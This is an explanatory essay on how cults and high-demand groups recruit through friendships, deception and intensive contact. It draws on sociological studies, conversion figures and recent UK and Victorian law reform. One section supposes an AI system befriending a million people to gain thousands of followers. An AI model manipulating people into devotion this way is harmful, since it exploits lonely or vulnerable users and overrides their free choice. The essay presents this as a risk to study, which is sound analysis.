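# How cults and other high-demand groups recruit through relationships, and what this implies for AI systems

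## What are high-demand groups, and what does coercive control mean?

A high-demand group is one that asks for a large share of its members' time, money, obedience and social life. Many are small churches or communes, but the term also covers political sects, therapy circles and personal-growth courses. In The Family Survival Trust's *Coercive Control in Cultic Groups in the United Kingdom* (2025), the 105 survey respondents described 36 such groups, including religious, spiritual and personal-growth groups.

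These groups recruit mainly through personal relationships, which members build with a newcomer over weeks or months. Most of the people they contact never join, and many of those who do join leave later. The few who stay may give up savings, careers and families.

### Cult, new religious movement, high-demand group

People disagree about what to call these groups. The everyday word is "cult", but scholars mostly avoid it. The Church of England's advice page *What is truth?* notes that most people who study these groups say "new religious movements" or "minority" religions. A new religious movement is a recently founded religious group, whether or not it harms anyone. That term suits a sociologist who wants to find out how many members come to harm, because calling a group a cult more or less assumes that it is harmful.

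Clinicians who treat former members, and former members themselves, often keep the word "cult" because they want other people to recognise the harm. Some people are both, such as Maria Esguerra, a psychologist who grew up in a group called the Children of God, whom Steven Hassan (2026) interviewed in *Inside Australia's Landmark Cult Inquiry Report*. Even former members can dislike the word. In *What Happens to the Cult Inquiry Now?*, Clare McIvor (2026), an Australian campaigner, calls the group she left a cult, although she hates doing so because people she loves still run it.

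For a question about recruitment, "high-demand group" works better than either. It implies nothing about a group's age, creed or harmfulness, and an outsider can check whether it applies by counting the hours, money and friendships members give up. Politicians have begun to use it too. In a Westminster debate in March 2026, the MP Tessa Munt spoke of "high-demand religious organisations" that look like cults (Parallel Parliament, *Small Religious Organisations*, 2026). The closely related term "high-control group" adds an accusation that leaders control members. A convent may demand nearly everything of a nun who knew what she was choosing and is free to leave, so high demand and coercion need separate evidence.

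### Coercive control, in couples and in groups

Coercive control is a lasting pattern of isolation, monitoring, dependence and threat that takes away a person's freedom to decide, though single acts may look minor. The idea comes from work on domestic abuse. A husband who reads his wife's messages, keeps her bank card and sulks when she visits her sister may leave her with no money and no one to call after three years, though he may commit no crime on any particular day.

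The UK made such a pattern a crime in the Serious Crime Act 2015. The text of the offence appears in The Family Survival Trust's *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in the Wider Community* (2022), a proposal by a British charity that supports people affected by cults. A prosecutor has to show that

- the accused behaved in a controlling or coercive way repeatedly or continuously;
- accused and victim were "personally connected", which broadly means partners, former partners or relatives;
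- the behaviour had a serious effect, either fear of violence on at least two occasions or distress bad enough to disrupt daily life substantially;
- the accused knew, or ought to have known, that it would.

The maximum sentence is five years. Home Office guidance from the same year lists typical behaviours, including cutting a person off from friends and family, monitoring their time, and deciding what they wear and when they sleep. Only some of these are crimes in themselves.

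Leaders of a group can do everything on that list. The Trust points out that the list closely matches what the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, after studying techniques used in China in the 1950s, called "milieu control", the control of a person's surroundings and contacts. The Trust therefore wants Parliament to drop the personal connection requirement from the offence. Courts would then consider only the behaviour, and would not have to decide whether a defendant's organisation was a cult, a company, a gang or a family. However, the Trust's draft leaves the government's lawyers to resolve the hard question of who is guilty when many members act together.

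Coercive control in a group differs from control in a couple mainly in who does the controlling. An abusive partner usually acts alone, but in a group, authority may pass through several layers of leaders, and ordinary members do much of the enforcing. Someone who reports a friend's doubts to an elder, and then stops visiting that friend, is helping to control another person while living under the same control. People who leave high-control religious groups may also lose family, friends, home and income all at once, according to Humanists UK's *MPs call on Government to fund support* (2026).

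### The Victorian inquiry

The fullest recent official attempt to deal with this comes from the Australian state of Victoria. In April 2025 the lower house of its parliament asked a committee of MPs to examine "cults and organised fringe groups", how they recruit and control members, and what coercive control does to people. The committee received 291 submissions and 317 answers to an anonymous questionnaire that also covered recruitment, and held eight days of hearings. On 29 July 2026 it published its two-volume report, *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (Parliament of Victoria, 2026), with 98 findings and 39 recommendations.

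The committee advised the government never to define "cult" in law, although the word was in the title of its own inquiry. It argued that nobody agrees on a definition, that a legal label could infringe human rights, and that the word draws attention to a group's beliefs when the harm comes from its actions. The committee instead used the term "coercive high-control groups" and offered signs for telling them from safe groups. In a safe group, people join voluntarily and know what they are joining, can voice doubt without punishment, and can leave without serious risk to family ties, friendships, money or safety.

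Its main legal proposal is a new crime of group-based coercion. The committee considered widening the domestic law, as the British campaigners want, but decided against it. Witnesses had warned that a law written for couples is poorly suited to cases with many perpetrators who change over time, that police might mistake victims for offenders, and that the change could draw attention and money away from family violence. The committee asked the government to refer the drafting to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, the state's advisory body on legislation, which would report by July 2028. A bill would follow by February 2029.

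The committee set out what the drafters must consider. Prosecutors would have to prove a sustained course of conduct, and control pervasive enough to suppress a person's capacity to live, think or act independently of the group. They would also have to prove that the accused intended the coercion, or knew or should have known of it. They would not have to prove that the group was a cult. A victim's apparent consent would be no defence if the coercion had produced it. Blame would fall mainly on those who build the system of control and profit from it, and less on members who enforce it under duress.

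A different government will now decide whether any of this becomes law. According to the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026), ministers have six months to respond, so the deadline is the end of January 2027. The committee ceased to exist when the parliament expired on 3 November, and on 28 November the governing Labor party lost the state election to the Liberals and their Nationals partners. No reply seems to have appeared by early December. Writing two days after the vote, McIvor noted that three former committee members now sit on the government side, but she feared that the new premier, Jess Wilson, might quietly shelve the reform to satisfy the party's conservatives. Victoria did pass a coercive control law in 2026, but by McIvor's account it covers only intimate partners.

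British ministers have so far kept to the same boundary. In February 2026 the Home Office minister Sarah Jones refused to extend the 2015 offence to cults and gangs, arguing that a wider offence would be less clear and so harder for police to investigate (Parallel Parliament, *Domestic Abuse*, 2026). Sam Carling, a Labour MP who grew up as a Jehovah's Witness, reopened the subject in a Commons debate on 16 November, citing the Victorian report and existing laws in France, Belgium and Luxembourg (Carling, *Change the law to protect against abuse by cults and religious groups*, 2026). One of his cases was Rachael Reign, who joined the Universal Church of the Kingdom of God at 13. *MPs call for action on cults and high control religious groups* (The Phoenix Newspaper, 2026) reports that she heard warnings there that the devil would use people close to her to turn her against the church. The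 minister who replied, Alex Davies-Jones, praised Carling's speech and promised a meeting about changing the law, according to *Scientology abuses get airing in UK Parliament* (2026) by Tony Ortega, a journalist who campaigns against Scientology.

### What the critics say

The sharpest criticism of the Victorian report comes from Bernard Doherty (2026), in *Anti-Cultism Down Under. 1. The Victorian Inquiry Report Release Debacle*, an article in the online magazine *Bitter Winter*. The magazine is a party to the dispute. It had already published a series of articles warning about the inquiry, and Doherty had told religious groups in the magazine that they should worry. He accepts that some of the testimony describes real and possibly criminal abuse, and wants the police to deal with it.

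The first complaint is about evidence. Doherty objects that the committee took its list of worrying behaviours mainly from anti-cult books, ran an unsound survey, and filled its hearings with aggrieved former members and their allies. He is right about the survey, at least if it is used to estimate how common harm is. Of those who answered, 94.9% reported psychological harm, but people who had suffered were the most likely to answer, and the committee admits that nobody can know the full extent of these groups in Victoria. Legislators can still decide that a kind of conduct should be a crime without knowing how common it is. The complaint about witnesses needs a qualification, because opponents did testify. Transcripts from the Parliament of Victoria (2025) show that the religious-freedom group Freedom for Faith gave evidence, and McIvor reports that the Australian Christian Lobby told the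 inquiry existing laws were enough.

Doherty also argues that the committee has only renamed old ideas, with "coercive high-control group" standing for the cult stereotype and "group-based coercion" for brainwashing, the disputed idea that a group can use techniques to overpower a person's will. This criticism has some merit. The Family Survival Trust's proposal treats coercive control, mind control and brainwashing as names for much the same thing. The Victorian committee wants the drafters to consider conduct that restructures a person's identity or capacity for independent thought, which is close to what brainwashing theorists used to describe. But the committee's insistence on proof of conduct makes a difference, because a court can establish from witnesses and documents that leaders took away a member's phone and wages, whatever its view of theories about the mind.

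Consent is the harder problem. Suppose a woman has given her house to a religious community, no longer sees her brothers, and says that she is happy. If coercion produced her consent, the proposed law would disregard it. But the court would first have to find evidence of coercion beyond her own account, and much of the outward evidence could look the same in a strict but honest community. The committee's signs of a safe group help only partly, since people can lose friends by leaving almost any close-knit church, even if no leader planned it. One critic in a news report that CultNEWS101 (2025) reposted called this danger "scope creep", meaning that lawmakers widen a law slightly to catch a particular harm and begin to catch ordinary devotion. The committee conceded much of the point, warning that a badly designed offence could capture voluntary participation, and said it could not settle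 the legal questions itself.

### Why recruitment figures matter for AI

Almost everyone who testified in Victoria about their own membership had joined a group or been born into one. People who met a recruiter and decided not to join had little reason to write to a parliamentary committee. The testimony can therefore show what recruitment and control are like from inside, but not how often recruitment works.

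A conversion rate is the share of a stated starting group who join. The starting group might be everyone a member approached in the street, or only the guests who stayed for a weekend workshop, so the same organisation can look ineffective by the first count and very effective by the second. Retention is the share of joiners who are still members after a stated time. Conversion means taking up a group's view of the world, and it comes in degrees. In verbal conversion a person professes the belief, while in total conversion they put their life at the group's disposal. People seem to move from verbal to total conversion more through company than argument, particularly through affective bonds (emotional ties to particular people) and intensive interaction (daily or hourly contact with committed members). It also helps if the newcomer has structural availability, meaning few competing ties and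 duties.

All of this takes recruiter labour, the hours members spend finding, befriending and instructing possible recruits. To use invented numbers, if befriending one person takes a hundred hours and one in fifty joins, each recruit requires five thousand hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. At that rate, a group of forty people who also have jobs will grow slowly.

A large language model is an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation, and it is the basis of today's chatbots and AI companions. Because such a system can hold a great many conversations at once, the record of high-demand groups is some of the best available evidence on what patient, personal persuasion by AI might achieve. The groups' low conversion rates have two possible explanations. There may be a persuasion ceiling, a limit on how many people can be won over regardless of skill or effort,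 in which case a persuader more capable than the most determined humans might also win few people. Or the recruiters may only have run out of time, and would have won many more people with a hundred hours for everyone they met.

Even a firm limit on the share of people who can be recruited would not rule out serious harm. At one in fifty, a system that befriended a million people would still gain twenty thousand followers, and it took only a small inner circle of the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo to release nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

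Recruiters spend the most time on people who already seem most likely to join or most useful to have, so comparing joining rates with hours spent doesn't reliably show how much the time itself matters. Someone who joined after a hundred hours might have joined after twenty, and we can learn very little from people who received ten minutes about how they would have responded to a hundred hours.

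## How does a group turn a stranger into a member?

The best-known account of how people join a high-demand group is based on observations of a very small one. In 1959 a Korean missionary came to a university town in the Pacific Northwest of the United States to find followers for a self-proclaimed messiah. In two years she won five people who devoted themselves entirely to the cause. In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) tried to explain how these five and later converts came to join. The sociologists changed all the names, calling the missionary Miss Lee, but the group was the first American following of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church.

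Members typically lived together in shared houses, paid their wages from menial jobs into a common fund, and spent their free time looking for more converts. Their wages supported Miss Lee, so she could lead and teach full time. They expected God to restore the Garden of Eden on earth by 1967.

### The seven conditions

Lofland and Stark described recruitment as a funnel that in principle started with every American and narrowed with each of seven conditions. They thought a person had to meet the first six to profess the belief sincerely, and all seven to devote their life to the group.

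The first condition is tension, a painful and lasting gap between the life a person has and the one they had imagined. Minnie Mae, who had married at 15 and had three children, wondered if life had passed her by. Merwin went bankrupt after the city condemned a large house he had bought to rent to students. Elmer saw himself as a young Edison and was collecting parts for a tiny helicopter for herding cattle, but he had lasted only one semester at each of two colleges. Lofland and Stark admitted that many people who never join anything have worse troubles.

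The second condition is that the person looks for religious answers to such troubles. People may instead blame their own psyche and see a psychiatrist, or blame society and turn to radical politics. One former soldier never settled on one explanation, and moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital. The third condition is that the churches the person already knows have disappointed them, so that they come to think of themselves as a religious seeker. One man had been going to Religious Science in the morning and a fundamentalist church in the evening. The seekers disagreed about a good deal, but they all believed that spirits intervene in the world and that each person is on earth for a purpose, and Miss Lee's doctrine specified the spirits and the purpose.

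Conditions four through seven concern what happens around and after the first meeting. The fourth is a turning point, when old commitments have ended or failed and something new is possible. Bertha, another young housewife, had just moved to an unfamiliar town. Minnie Mae's youngest child no longer kept her at home. Others had recently left school or failed an important examination.

Fifth, the recruit forms an emotional bond with at least one member. People became fond of the members while they still found the doctrine doubtful or even "way out", and Lofland and Stark concluded that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Lester, a graduate student and the most intellectual of the converts, had already turned his life over to Miss Lee when he said he had not entirely reconciled her teaching with his intellect. He said she kept answering his questions and he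 was beginning to close the gaps. Miss Lee herself had moved into the messiah's house in Korea because she enjoyed his company, and decided only later that his message was true.

Most of these bonds were older than the group. Bertha lived in a hamlet of half a dozen houses outside the town and was the first there to take up Miss Lee's views. Her two friends among the neighbours, Minnie Mae and Alice, followed. So did Alice's husband, Merwin, and Elmer, who worked with Merwin at a plywood factory. Miss Lee had to form a new friendship with only one of these five converts.

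The sixth condition is that the person has no ties outside the group strong enough to pull them back. Lester knew plenty of people through campus religious groups, but none of them was a close friend. A German immigrant didn't tell his mother until months after he had made up his mind, and she then disowned him. In the clearest case, the conversion failed. A newly married student in his final year at the state university grew close to Lester and Miss Lee and began to speak up for the doctrine. His wife tried to accept it but seemed ashamed to be at the meetings. One night, just before prayers, he rushed in and announced in tears that he was finished with the group. He still thought the message was probably true, and he took months to stop believing it.

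These six conditions produce only verbal conversion. Lofland and Stark added a seventh, intensive interaction, for total conversion. Bertha and her four neighbours professed the new belief for many months without devoting themselves to it. Then Miss Lee and Elmer moved into Alice and Merwin's house, which put her within a few dozen yards of the other two women. Daily contact with her gradually led all five to give the group their time and possessions. Members later made a point of getting people to move in. They pressed the German immigrant's older sister for 11 months before she left her private apartment. Within two months of the move, she had gone from lukewarm belief to complete dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

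### What 21 converts can show

By mid-1963 there were 21 converts, and Lofland and Stark had full information on all seven conditions for 15 of them. All 15 fitted the model, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the researchers had built the model from these same people. They also interviewed people who took an interest but never joined, and report that many of them met the early conditions, but give no count. They had no comparison group of similar Americans who had never met Miss Lee, so nobody can tell whether thwarted ambition was more common among the converts than among their neighbours.

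The researchers began observing the group from inside in early 1962, but Miss Lee had moved in with Alice and Merwin before the group left for a larger city in December 1960. The researchers therefore had to rely on people's memories of that episode, which best illustrates the seventh condition. The group grew to more than 150 adherents by the end of 1964, so the model describes its slowest period, when a single missionary was recruiting through a few friendships.

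Lofland and Stark warned that a model drawn from one small sect might not apply widely. Lofland seems to have wavered on this. A year later he called its application "universal", but according to Breschel's encyclopedia entry on him, he later maintained that he had meant the model only as an example of how to build one for a particular movement. By then other researchers were testing it on many kinds of groups.

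### Which conditions survived

*The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) is the most careful retest. David Snow spent a year and a half as a nominal convert in Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement of Japanese origin whose members chant to a small sacred scroll. Members did not have to live together, unlike Miss Lee's followers. He and Cynthia Phillips also interviewed 15 core members and drew a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, 330 of which had enough detail about how the person had joined.

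The testimonies are weak evidence for the model's claim about tension. Their writers recalled an average of three personal problems each, but ordinary Americans report problems too. In a 1957 survey, 75% said they had had difficulties bringing up their children, and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. Some converts also said they had noticed their problems only after they began chanting. One young man had thought he was "pretty cool" at the time but later decided he had been "a total loser". Snow and Phillips concluded that conversion teaches people to retell their lives, so the misery in a convert's story may result from joining rather than cause it.

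They raised the same doubt about turning points. In 72% of the testimonies, converts mentioned something an outsider might call a turning point, such as a lost job, a divorce or the military draft. But the converts themselves used the phrase for other moments, usually ones that came after they had joined, such as a convention in San Diego for one woman.

Religious seeking had less support, since only 22% of the sample had been seekers, or had looked to religion for solutions, before they met the movement. A later review reasonably objected that the measures, which were coded from newspaper testimonies, made such an outlook hard to detect. The movement depended on strong outside ties rather than weak ones. Friends had recruited 58% of the sample and relatives another 24%. Leaders kept reminding members to look after their outside friendships, because every friend was a possible recruit.

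Snow's evidence supported the two remaining conditions, bonds with members and intensive interaction. Each of the 15 most active members of his local group had a bond with someone in the movement, and 13 of them had it before they joined. Interaction was intensive, although nobody had to move house. A junior leader, usually the recruiter, took charge of each newcomer. This leader visited them at home to correct their chanting, answered their questions, coaxed them to meetings and took them out to recruit strangers. Snow himself received phone calls at all hours and attended about three meetings a week. Members warned one another that a newcomer who lost touch with the junior leader would probably drift away.

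In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) then gathered every case study they knew of that reported on all seven conditions. They found ten, including the original study and the Nichiren Shoshu study, covering groups that ranged from Hare Krishna to the Mormons. The table shows their count beside the Nichiren Shoshu results.

| Condition | Nichiren Shoshu | Clearly present, out of ten studies |
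|---|---|---|
| Tension | Widely reported, perhaps reinterpreted later | 7 |
| Religious outlook on problems | Less than a quarter of converts | 6 |
| Seekership | Less than a quarter of converts | 6 |
| Turning point | Often identified only after joining | 5 |
| Bonds inside the group | Judged essential | 8 |
| Weak bonds outside it | Not needed | 6 |
| Intensive interaction | Judged essential | 9 |

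The tenth study, of Mormons, had no evidence either way about intensive interaction, though Greil and Rudy's text counts all ten as supporting it. Greil and Rudy asked readers to treat the whole exercise with extreme caution. Each study defined the conditions in its own way, and most assumed that anyone who joined had also changed their beliefs. Some people join first and believe later, if at all. One scholar of Hare Krishna suggested that members could be committed to taking part long before they understood the teaching.

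The count does show that the original model fits groups that the public looks down on and that require a complete change of life, as the Unification Church did. Seeking and weak outside ties mattered in those groups, but much less where members could keep their jobs and reputations. A new member of a respectable group has little reason to hide it from their parents, who may even approve. Greil and Rudy also cite one of the few direct comparisons of joiners with people who considered joining but did not. In that study, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter found that workshop guests who did not join the Unification Church had more outside ties than those who did.

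The evidence for the two surviving conditions also has weaknesses. Snow and Phillips rejected tension as a cause partly because they had no control group, but they had none for friendship either. They found that most members had a friend or relative in the movement, but not how many people with such a friend stayed out. In 1965 Lofland and Stark had already noted that quite a few romantic attachments to members did not lead to conversion. The evidence on interaction is also somewhat circular. If a total convert is someone who gives their life to the group, most total converts will spend a great deal of time with it. The order of events is better evidence, as when people who had agreed with the group's beliefs for months became fully active soon after Miss Lee moved in. Even there, Alice and Merwin were presumably well disposed to her already, since they gave her a room.

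Sociologists who followed a wandering UFO group in the 1970s found an exception to the rule that people join through relationships. Recruits almost never formed close ties with members before joining, and got little support from them afterwards. Snow and Phillips replied that these recruits were not true converts because they already held similar beliefs, but this preserves the rule only by narrowing what counts as conversion. The group later became Heaven's Gate, and in 1997 its leader and 38 followers killed themselves together. It seems that some people can become totally committed without a friend to lead them there, if the ideas suit them well enough beforehand.

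### Dinners, weekends and workshops

Miss Lee's success depended a good deal on luck. If Bertha had lived in a street where nobody talked to the neighbours, recruitment might have stopped with her. In *Becoming a World-Saver Revisited* (1977), Lofland went back to the same movement about a decade later. He described its recruiting in the early 1960s as "weak, haphazard, and bumbling", with converts often arriving almost by accident. From about 1972 the church had a system, which he thought might prove one of the most effective ever devised.

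"Becoming a World-Saver Revisited", John Lofland's 1977 paper on the Unification Church, divides recruitment into five phases: picking up, hooking, encapsulating, loving and committing. A member struck up a conversation with a stranger in a public place and invited them to dinner. There, members flattered the guest and found out what interested them. They then invited the guest to a weekend in the country, and those who enjoyed it could stay for a longer workshop. Lectures, songs, games and discussions filled the days, and a member stayed close to each guest throughout. In the final phase, committing, members gradually introduced guests to the movement's work.

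The sequence fits the later conditions of the 1965 model into a few days. The guest forms the affective bond over dinner. A weekend at a remote site then provides intensive interaction and keeps the guest away from friends who might have objected, at least until Sunday night. Miss Lee had taken many months to bring about the same combination by moving into someone's house. Galanter, who watched a two-day workshop, noted that enough members sat in each small discussion group to keep it on the leaders' themes, and that they could often head off a doubt before a guest voiced it.

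Organising recruitment this way reduces only some of the recruiters' work. One lecturer can address a whole room, but each guest still needs a companion for the weekend, and most guests go home without joining.

### Love-bombing and hidden identities

People often call the warmth of such weekends love-bombing, or showering a newcomer with affection and attention to draw them in. The Parliament of Victoria's 2026 report lists it among the tactics of coercive groups. A survivors' organisation told the Australian inquiry about one church that encouraged members to take each newcomer out as often as possible, which gave the newcomer a ready-made community and left less time for old friends. One man remembered that when he visited his brother's church as a lonely boy, there were beach trips and camping, everyone was interested in him, and he was miserable when he went home.

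Much of this would look like kindness in any youth group, and often it is kindness. Nichiren Shoshu expected its junior leaders to build a warm, close relationship with every new member, and a leader assigned to befriend someone may still come to care about them. Love-bombing is therefore hard to identify from the affection alone. Better signs are whether the affection stops when the newcomer says no, and whether the people offering it have been honest about who they are.

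The early Unification Church has a poor record on honesty. Lofland and Stark mention in a footnote that members found recruits mainly by going to religious gatherings and pretending to be seekers. Lester went to a retreat for followers of the psychic Edgar Cayce to do this. A young housewife there felt love for him, as if he were her brother, before they had spoken. When she sought him out, he took her to the beach and told her that the messiah was on earth.

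Concealment continued as the church grew. Galanter estimated from conversations with members around the country that deception had brought in about half of the new members in the peak years of the early 1970s. He described recruitment in the San Francisco Bay Area, the main source of new members, as generally surreptitious. His estimate was not based on a count, but members had little reason to exaggerate the deception.

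Witnesses in Victoria described very similar methods half a century later. A woman who gave evidence as Gloria had agreed to answer what a young man said was a university survey. He asked her to choose between emojis of praying hands, a dancer and a plane. She picked the hands because she had grown up in a Christian family, and the conversation moved on to religion. From her answer he could also judge, within a minute or so, whether to spend more time on her. Another person attended a Bible class three evenings a week, for about three hours each time, without knowing who ran it. The organisers discouraged students from exchanging contact details and told them not to discuss the lessons with family or friends, who might be confused. Ahona Guha, a clinical psychologist, had joined a group through free online courses on meditation and similar subjects. She testified that its controlling side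 became clear only around the third or fourth course, when people had usually been involved for about six months.

The committee concluded that coercive groups typically hide their full purpose at first and reveal it in stages, and that this sets them apart from groups that recruit openly. It did not judge whether any particular organisation was coercive, and we cannot tell from this kind of testimony how common such deception is. The conclusion fits well with what the sociologists found about the order of events. If people come to believe what their friends believe, a recruiter with an unpopular creed gains by withholding the group's name until the friendship has formed. A stranger who hears the name on the street can walk away without losing anything, but after six months, leaving may mean losing most of the people one sees every week. It is less certain whether concealment raises the number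 who join, because none of these studies compared recruits who learned the name at the start with those who learned it late.

Deception also complicates an old argument about free choice. Greil and Rudy thought that joining a strange religion works like any other kind of socialisation, and saw no need for a special theory of brainwashing. Snow and Phillips found little if any evidence that most conversions of the period were involuntary. They may all be right about the psychology, but a person can make friends and come to share their opinions in the ordinary way without ever having agreed to join the organisation that sent those friends.

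### The Victorian questionnaire

The most recent figures on first contact come from the Parliament of Victoria's *Lived experiences of cults and high-control groups*, published in September 2025 during the same inquiry. It summarises the 317 questionnaire answers. Asked how the group or its leader had first made contact, respondents gave these answers most often:

- through a friend or family member, 38.2%;
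- born into the group, 22.1%;
- during a time of personal hardship, 11.7%;
- at school, university or work, 10.7%;
- at a religious or spiritual event, 10.1%.

Social media and approaches in public places were also options, but neither reached the top five. Some free-text answers closely resemble what the older studies describe. One respondent described a group in which the recruiter poses as a fellow newcomer, befriends the recruit and passes information about them to superiors.

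The percentages can overlap because respondents could tick as many answers as they liked. "Hardship" describes when contact happened, not how, so the same person might well have ticked both hardship and a friend. The form did not offer "born into" as an option. The committee created that category afterwards from what people had written under "other", so it would not include someone born into a group who ticked only "friend or family member". It may have missed many such people, since the same document reports separately that 63.4% had become involved through family in some way, whether by birth, by marriage or by following a relative. About 15% of respondents were describing someone else's experience.

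More importantly, people who joined and were content, or who declined to join, had little reason to respond, a problem that also affects the rest of the inquiry's testimony. The 38.2% is therefore a share of respondents, not the chance that a friend's invitation will succeed. The 11.7% also doesn't measure how much hardship raises the risk of joining, because nobody asked how many Victorians were going through hardship but didn't join a group.

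Still, mostly unhappy people answered the questionnaire, while enthusiastic members wrote the Nichiren Shoshu testimonies for their movement's own newspaper, so the two sources are biased in opposite directions. In both, recruitment through friends and relatives was much more common than recruitment through strangers, which makes it unlikely that either group invented the pattern. The pattern might only mean that members mostly invite people they already know. Finding out whether a friend's invitation works better than a stranger's would require counting all the invitations, including those people turned down.

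## How many of the people contacted join and stay?

A few researchers have counted the people who did not join. The best-known count comes from London, where the sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential Unification Church workshop during 1979. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90% of them did not join, and that most of those who did left voluntarily within two years.

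### Weekend guests

Members accompanied guests as closely in London as at the American workshops, often even to the bathroom. Barker used this to test the popular theory of brainwashing. If the surroundings alone decided the outcome, everyone who attended the weekend should have joined.

Summaries of her results differ slightly. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book, reported that 10% of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and that 4% were full-time members two years later. In another summary, 8% joined for more than a week and just under 4% remained in 1981. The gap between 8% and 10% may come from people who joined for only a few days. In both summaries, fewer than half of the joiners were still there after two years.

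A church member asked Barker whether she would study the movement if it gave her access, and she spent about two years securing her own terms, including independent research funding and a list of the British membership. Opponents of the church accused her of being a Moonie or of letting the movement use her. She also took part in these disputes herself, defending academics who attended conferences the church had paid for. But her critics quote the same percentages she does, and they object to the conclusions she drew from them.

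Galanter had made a similar count of 104 workshop guests in the United States. He found that 71% left after the first two-day workshop and 9% eventually joined. Barker thought the two sets of results were remarkably similar. But 9% of 104 is only nine people, so Galanter's figure would have changed noticeably if a couple of guests had decided differently.

The joining rate in Galanter's data also depends heavily on which starting group is counted. Of everyone who came for the first two days, 9% joined, but nearly a third of those who stayed on after that did.

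The joining rate also depends on the stage at which counting starts. Barker's guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with a religious group, which most people would not do. BRIN, an online catalogue of British religious statistics, lists 1,621 applicants to the London workshops in her data for 1978 and 1979. If about a hundred people joined, they would be 10% of a thousand guests but only 6% of those applicants. The applications may cover a longer period than the attendance figures, so the 6% is only an illustration. Nobody seems to have counted the people whom members spoke to in the street to get those applications.

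Without a count like Barker's, it is hard to tell from a movement's size how well it recruits. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, puts British membership in the late 1970s and 1980s at a few hundred at most, although both the church and its opponents claimed many more. Converts were more likely to be counted than people who left. Her workshop figures imply that about forty of one year's guests in London joined and stayed for two years. That is a lot for a movement that small, provided that older members did not leave just as fast.

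Retention can vary a good deal even within one group. William Bainbridge and Rodney Stark, Lofland's co-author on the early Unification Church, studied a sect that expected the world to end soon. According to Everton's *Networks and Religion*, they found that 14% of members who were close relatives of the leaders left, compared with 25% of those related to the leaders less directly, for instance by marriage, and two-thirds of those with no relatives in the group.

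### Doorsteps and living rooms

The Mormon church supplied the most striking figures on how recruitment varies with the way people first meet it. It is far larger and more respectable than the Unification Church was, but it asks a good deal of its members, including a tenth of their income and, for many young people, two years of missionary work at their own or their family's expense. It also keeps careful records. Stark and Bainbridge obtained its data for all missionaries in the state of Washington in 1976 and 1977, and published the results in 1980. The table follows the version in Everton (2013), *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?*

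| How the missionaries met the person | Share who joined |
|---|---|
| Door-to-door call, no Mormon friend involved | 0.1% |
| Referral, without naming the Mormon who suggested it | 7% |
| Referral, naming the Mormon who suggested it | 8% |
| Mormon friend or relative set up the appointment | 34% |
| Meeting in the home of a Mormon friend or relative | 50% |

Some of the 500-fold difference in conversion rates probably reflects who attends, rather than the effect of meeting in a friend's home. People who accept an invitation to meet two missionaries at a friend's house usually know the purpose, and those who dislike the idea can make an excuse. Members also choose whom to invite. Stark (1998), in *The Basis of Mormon Success*, repeats the figures of one in a thousand and 50%, and adds that missionaries often arrive after friends or relatives have already brought someone to a serious level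 of interest.

An article in the church's own magazine, which Stark and Bainbridge quoted, told members to build close friendships with non-Mormons, avoid or play down religion while doing so, and mention their church only later. The missionaries' records begin near the end of that process. Suppose a Mormon couple befriends ten neighbours, and only one ever agrees to meet the missionaries. If half of such meetings lead to a baptism, the missionaries would report a success rate of 50%, but the couple can expect only 5% of the neighbours they befriend to convert, perhaps after several years of socialising.

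Referrals are a little easier to interpret, because the person may not have agreed to anything yet. A referral that left out the friend's name did almost as well as one that included it (7% against 8%). Members may have been good at picking people who were likely to join, since an unnamed friend can't exert much pressure. People may also have guessed who had sent the missionaries.

Like the Victorian questionnaire, the share of existing members who came in through friends doesn't tell us how many of the people contacted join or stay. Everton reproduces a table of such shares from older studies. In one sample of Pentecostals, 79% had come in through relatives or friends, while in a sample of 63 Hare Krishna devotees, 97% had come in some other way. The devotees had to cut their ties outside the movement, which left them hardly anyone but strangers to recruit, so the 97% doesn't show that they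 were unusually good at approaching strangers.

### A year in southern Brazil

Newer Mormon data come closer to separating friendship from prior interest. Poulsen (2026), in *What Missionary Activities Lead to Baptisms?*, analysed weekly reports covering 233 missionaries over the whole of 2011 in the Brazil Santa Maria Mission, where he had been a missionary himself. Missionaries worked in pairs, used pocket planners to tally the people they approached and the lessons they taught, and reported the totals to the mission's leaders each week. Some probably exaggerated, for instance by counting a long chat in a park as a lesson. Baptisms would have been hard to invent, because each required signed paperwork.

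In an average week, a pair of missionaries found about eight people who took a first lesson and agreed to another. The pair taught about 20 lessons, five of them with a local church member present, and averaged 0.22 baptisms, or one every four or five weeks. That is about 90 lessons per baptism. At 30 to 60 minutes a lesson, the pair taught for 45 to 90 hours per convert, in addition to the time they spent finding people to teach. The true figures are probably a little lower, because for three months of the year the missionaries also counted lessons to existing members.

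Poulsen wanted to know which activities came before baptisms. In simplified form, his model is

baptisms(i, t) = Σ β(v, s) × activity(v, i, t − s) + area(i) + week(t) + missionaries(i, t) + error

where i is a mission area, t a week, v a kind of activity, such as lessons with a member present, and s the number of weeks earlier that it took place, from zero to five. Each β estimates how many extra baptisms go with one extra unit of that activity, while the other activities stay the same. The area, week and missionary terms prevent a friendly town, a busy season or a gifted missionary from passing for the effect of a lesson.

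A hundred extra lessons with a member present were associated with about 1.6 more baptisms the following week, compared with about 0.9 more for a hundred extra lessons without one. Approaching more strangers, or finding more people willing to take lessons, was not associated with any increase in baptisms, even when Poulsen looked 11 weeks ahead. He concluded that missionaries in Santa Maria would probably have done better to spend less time searching and more time persuading local members to attend lessons.

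The study still does not separate friendship from prior interest, as Poulsen acknowledges. Missionaries may try harder to bring a member when the person they are teaching already seems likely to join, and his model cannot account for how keen each person was because the reports contain only weekly totals. He looked for something that would change the missionaries' activities without affecting anyone's interest in religion. He tried local rainfall, but it made no measurable difference to what they did. A mission could settle the matter fairly easily by drawing lots to decide which lessons a member attends.

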